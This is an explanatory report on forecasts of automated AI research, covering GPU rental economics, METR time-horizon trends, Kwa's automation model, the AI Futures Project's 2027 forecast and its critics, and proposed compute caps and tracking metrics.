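Suppose a GPU produces a million tokens an hour, which sell for $4. Better software doubles its output, and competition lowers the price to $3 per million. Customers now pay 25% less for each token, but the GPU earns $6 an hour instead of $4, so companies will bid more to rent it. Normally higher rents would attract new supply, which would bring them back down, but that takes years when electrical transformers and memory chips are scarce.

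The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* says that the energy needed for each AI task is also falling, at a rate unprecedented in the history of energy. Total electricity consumption is still rising, because more people use AI and agents need more energy than simple questions do.

A research agent's model calls could therefore get cheaper while its experiments get more expensive. Higher prices would hardly matter for small experiments. If the hourly price of an H100 doubled from the November median, a five-minute run would cost 65 cents. But a 3,000 GPU-hour project would cost about $23,500 instead of $11,760, more than some university groups could afford.

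### Extrapolating coding ability

Most forecasts of coding ability extrapolate from METR's time horizons. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, calculated that horizons had recently been doubling every 3.5 months, twice as fast as before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027.

The reason was reinforcement learning. AI companies had used so little computing for it that they could increase that amount much faster than their total computing. Suppose reinforcement learning starts at 5% of training compute and grows tenfold a year, while the total grows 3.5-fold. Its share rises to 14% after one year and 41% after two. It would pass 100% in the third year, so its growth has to slow to the pace of the total before then.

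The 50% horizons measured so far don't show the slowdown. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours in November 2025. If horizons had doubled every seven months from then, the best models would have reached 16 hours a year later. Doubling every 3.5 months would have brought them to 54 hours. In November 2026, METR measured the best models at about 40 hours, a working week, which is much closer to the faster trend. In January 2026, Cotra had forecast 24 hours by the end of the year, with only a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. This comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks during the year.

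The 80% horizons are less impressive. Readers of *METR Time Horizons* pointed out that these had returned to their slower trend after OpenAI's o3 model in 2025, although they had previously grown together with the 50% horizons. OpenAI's data on real tasks show a similar gap. Companies may therefore have used up some of the easy gains from reinforcement learning without any effect on the headline 50% figure.

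The table extends the 50% horizon from 40 hours in November 2026 at two rates.

| Task length | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working month (170 hours) | Mid-2027 | Early 2028 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | Mid-2028 | Early 2030 |

Fithian found that difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it stayed flat. The best models have long passed that range, so this result makes the extrapolation more credible. But METR may have given its longest tasks to its most skilled people. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this bias and says it could change the doubling time.

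Progress will probably also differ by kind of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that agents do best at large jobs they can build up in small steps with frequent checks, and have more trouble with software that needs clever ideas or an understanding of the whole system, such as programs that run on many machines at once. Tuning a training script can be done in small, checked steps, while designing a new training method often takes clever ideas or an understanding of the whole system.

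Even a correct forecast of time horizons wouldn't give a date for automated research. *METR Time Horizons* guessed that companies would double the pace of their research when horizons reached about six months, in early 2028. METR found roughly that speedup at Anthropic in October 2026, when horizons were about a week.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has therefore looked for alternatives. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say that nobody knows what horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They prefer to extrapolate how much faster programmers at AI companies work with AI. Kwa found that changing the assumption in the group's earlier model about whether horizons grow faster than exponentially could move the forecast date of fully automated coding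 from 2028 to 2049.

### Dates for automated research

OpenAI aims to build a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites this goal. The most aggressive recent forecast is in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project.

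| Source | Milestone | Date | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's goal, 2025 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | The company's plans succeed |
| CSET workshop, July 2025 | High or full automation | No agreed date | Participants disagreed about bottlenecks |
| Kwa, February 2026 | 99% of AI research tasks automated | 2032 | Equal growth in effective compute multiplies the odds of automation equally |
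| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | METR's estimate of the speedup from AI is about right |

The forecasts differ partly because they use different milestones. Lifland and colleagues' milestone is a superhuman AI researcher, which they define as one so capable that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Kwa's milestone of 99% automation still leaves some work that only people can do.

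OpenAI's date is a target, and the company has a reason to sound confident. Still, its leaders and their competitors have a decent record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that most people, including AI experts and especially professional forecasters, had expected too little. Todd found company leaders slightly too optimistic, since what they promised within six months typically took six to 18 months. If the same ratio applied to the 15 months left before OpenAI's deadline, the automated researcher would arrive between March 2028 and September 2030.

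### Kwa's model

Kwa's model has eight parameters, against 33 in the AI Futures Project's. Its central quantity is *f*, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. This share depends on effective compute, which is the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the software:

*ln(f ÷ (1 − f)) = v × ln(effective compute ÷ E)*

*E* is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and *v* measures how quickly better models lead to more automation. Kwa assumed that *f* was between 25% and 50% in January 2026 and that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year. With 2.6-fold growth in computing, effective compute then grows 13-fold a year.

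A simplified calculation shows how much depends on *v*. It assumes that *f* starts at 37.5% and effective compute keeps growing 13-fold a year. Kwa puts 1/*v* between 1.5 and 4.2.

| 1/*v* | Growth in effective compute needed to go from 50% to 73% automation | Date of 99% automation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.5-fold | Early 2029 |
| 2.85 | 17-fold | Autumn 2031 |
| 4.2 | 67-fold | Spring 2034 |

In the full model, automation speeds up software progress, but each further improvement is harder to find. The median date is 2032. Kwa deliberately made some cautious assumptions, such as that AI never automates every task and that people's remaining work delays everything else. He wrote the model in about 15 hours and doesn't put much weight on the exact date, but he expects superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people slow it down.

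The model is hard to reconcile with what METR found at Anthropic eight months later. Research output in the model is

*output = (labor ÷ (1 − f))^α × computing^ζ*

At the midpoints of Kwa's ranges, α is about 0.21 and ζ about 0.69. Automating 99% of tasks would then make labor 100 times as productive but raise research output only 2.6-fold. For AI to have raised output 1.7-fold by October 2026, as Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's report, it would need to have automated about 92% of tasks, far above Kwa's 25% to 50% in January. Either automation advanced extremely fast in 2026, labor matters more than Kwa assumed, or AI contributed less to the speedup than METR thinks.

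### The AI Futures Project's move to 2027

The AI Futures Project has changed its forecast dates several times. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put fully automated coding three to five years later than the group's previous model did. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and in July they raised that estimate to about 75%. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish forecaster, gave a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

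METR's report on Anthropic, published on November 5, was the biggest reason for the change to 2027. Five days later, Lifland and colleagues published dates from several methods.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Linear growth in research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
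| Growth in the productivity gain from each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in the share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in self-reported productivity | Mid-2028 |

Much of the evidence comes from one company over one year, so the close agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The earliest date is also weak because it comes from keeping only the model runs that match a speedup of 1.7 by November 2026. Even the group's most aggressive model had given that speedup less than a 4% chance, so the date relies on a rare combination of assumptions in a model that had just failed. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason it failed but reached no strong conclusion, and they can't see the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

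*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes two objections that bear on research agents. The first is that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but not in experiment compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more GPUs. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, doubling experiment compute relative to its trend would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast. Dividing METR's 1.9 by 1.24 leaves a factor of about 1.5 to be explained by AI and everything else.

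Second, Tadepalli doubts the productivity figures. In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them up to 12 times as fast. In Greenblatt's model, even a sevenfold gain would mean that Anthropic should rather lose 98% of its researchers than its frontier models. In a survey, OpenAI's researchers said they would give up only 40% of headcount to keep frontier models, which by the same method implies that the models make each researcher about 1.3 times as fast. But the survey compared frontier models with the older GPT-5.2, so this estimate leaves out any speedup GPT-5.2 already provided.

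Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts more of METR's finding and now expects full automation much sooner. He is less sure that progress would then accelerate to superintelligence. An almost twofold speedup is evidence against the lowest caps on what labor can do with fixed computing, but it is consistent with a cap of 2.8, one of the values in the elasticity debate.

### Why new evidence may not settle the dispute

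Toner and colleagues describe four ways automation could develop. In the first, each advance helps automate more research, and progress accelerates. The second begins the same way, but good ideas get harder to find and progress levels off. In the third, AI speeds up coding and experiments while people remain the bottleneck for the rest, such as planning new research programs. In the fourth, progress keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

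These possibilities can look alike for years. If agents automate 80% of research tasks, one forecaster will conclude that the last 20% will soon follow, and another will conclude that agents have finished the tasks with clear scores and will now stall. The workshop's participants found that both sides could explain away contrary evidence. For example, when models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, skeptics blamed a lack of general intelligence, while others blamed the software around the models and expected a quick fix.

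So far, the trials of open-ended research best fit the third possibility, because agents did the engineering but chose weak experiments. But most of those trials used models from before autumn 2026, and METR has since found that newer models are better at designing evaluations.

### Limits on research computing and capability

Kwa's forecast and the one by Lifland and colleagues both set aside the possibility of a deliberate slowdown. Lifland and colleagues call for one, starting with an industry-wide pause and followed by an international agreement. Anthropic has a threshold for the point when AI makes progress twice as fast. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and METR's report suggests that it already has.

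On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards (*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, The Next Web, 2026). OpenAI suggested basing the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity is easy to game and that such a limit would push companies toward more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the recent progress in coding, so research agents might keep improving quickly under a perplexity limit.

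A cap on the computing that companies may use for AI research would affect agents more directly. At the midpoints of Kwa's ranges, halving research computing lowers research output by 38%, while halving the staff lowers it by 14%. The cap would have to cover all of a company's research, since the company would otherwise move any GPUs freed by a limit on one model to other projects, as OpenAI did in August. It would also need a rule for the computing that runs the agents, or companies could shift processors from experiments to agents. People who rent one GPU for five-minute experiments would probably be exempt, because enforcing a cap on them would be very difficult.

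### Indicators to track

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for the extent of automation, the pace of progress and people's ability to oversee it. The table lists the metrics that are most informative about research agents.

| Metric | Possible sign of more automation | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| How a company divides its computing | A larger share runs agents | Companies must classify each use |
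| Computing's share of research spending | The share rises | It can also rise because GPUs cost more |
| Researchers' time | Less coding, more checking | Tracking software raises privacy concerns |
| Results of people, agents and mixed teams on the same task | Agents alone match mixed teams | Skilled participants are expensive |
| Defects in agents' work, by level of human review | Unreviewed work has few defects | Someone has to find the defects |
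| Actions agents may take without approval | The list gets longer | Permission doesn't show that agents do the work well |
| Computing needed to reach a fixed test score | It falls faster than before | Better ideas from people have the same effect |

Chan and colleagues think companies can track the first two fairly easily. They recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, since the figures are commercially sensitive. Toner and colleagues would also track the share of computing that goes to experiments designed by AI, and whether people keep taking on new kinds of work as agents take over the old ones, as in the fourth possibility.

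Public data can cover some of the rest. The rental price per computation shows whether supply is catching up with demand. For coding, tracking the length of real tasks that agents finish 80% of the time is more useful than tracking another doubling of the 50% horizon, once impossible tasks are removed. Repeating METR's speedrun test with each new model would show whether agents can keep improving a program after the easy gains are gone.

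OpenAI's survey question could test the forecast for 2027 most directly. If the forecast is right, the median answer should rise from 40% of headcount to nearly 100% during that year, because a company with a superhuman AI researcher would give up all its human researchers to keep it.
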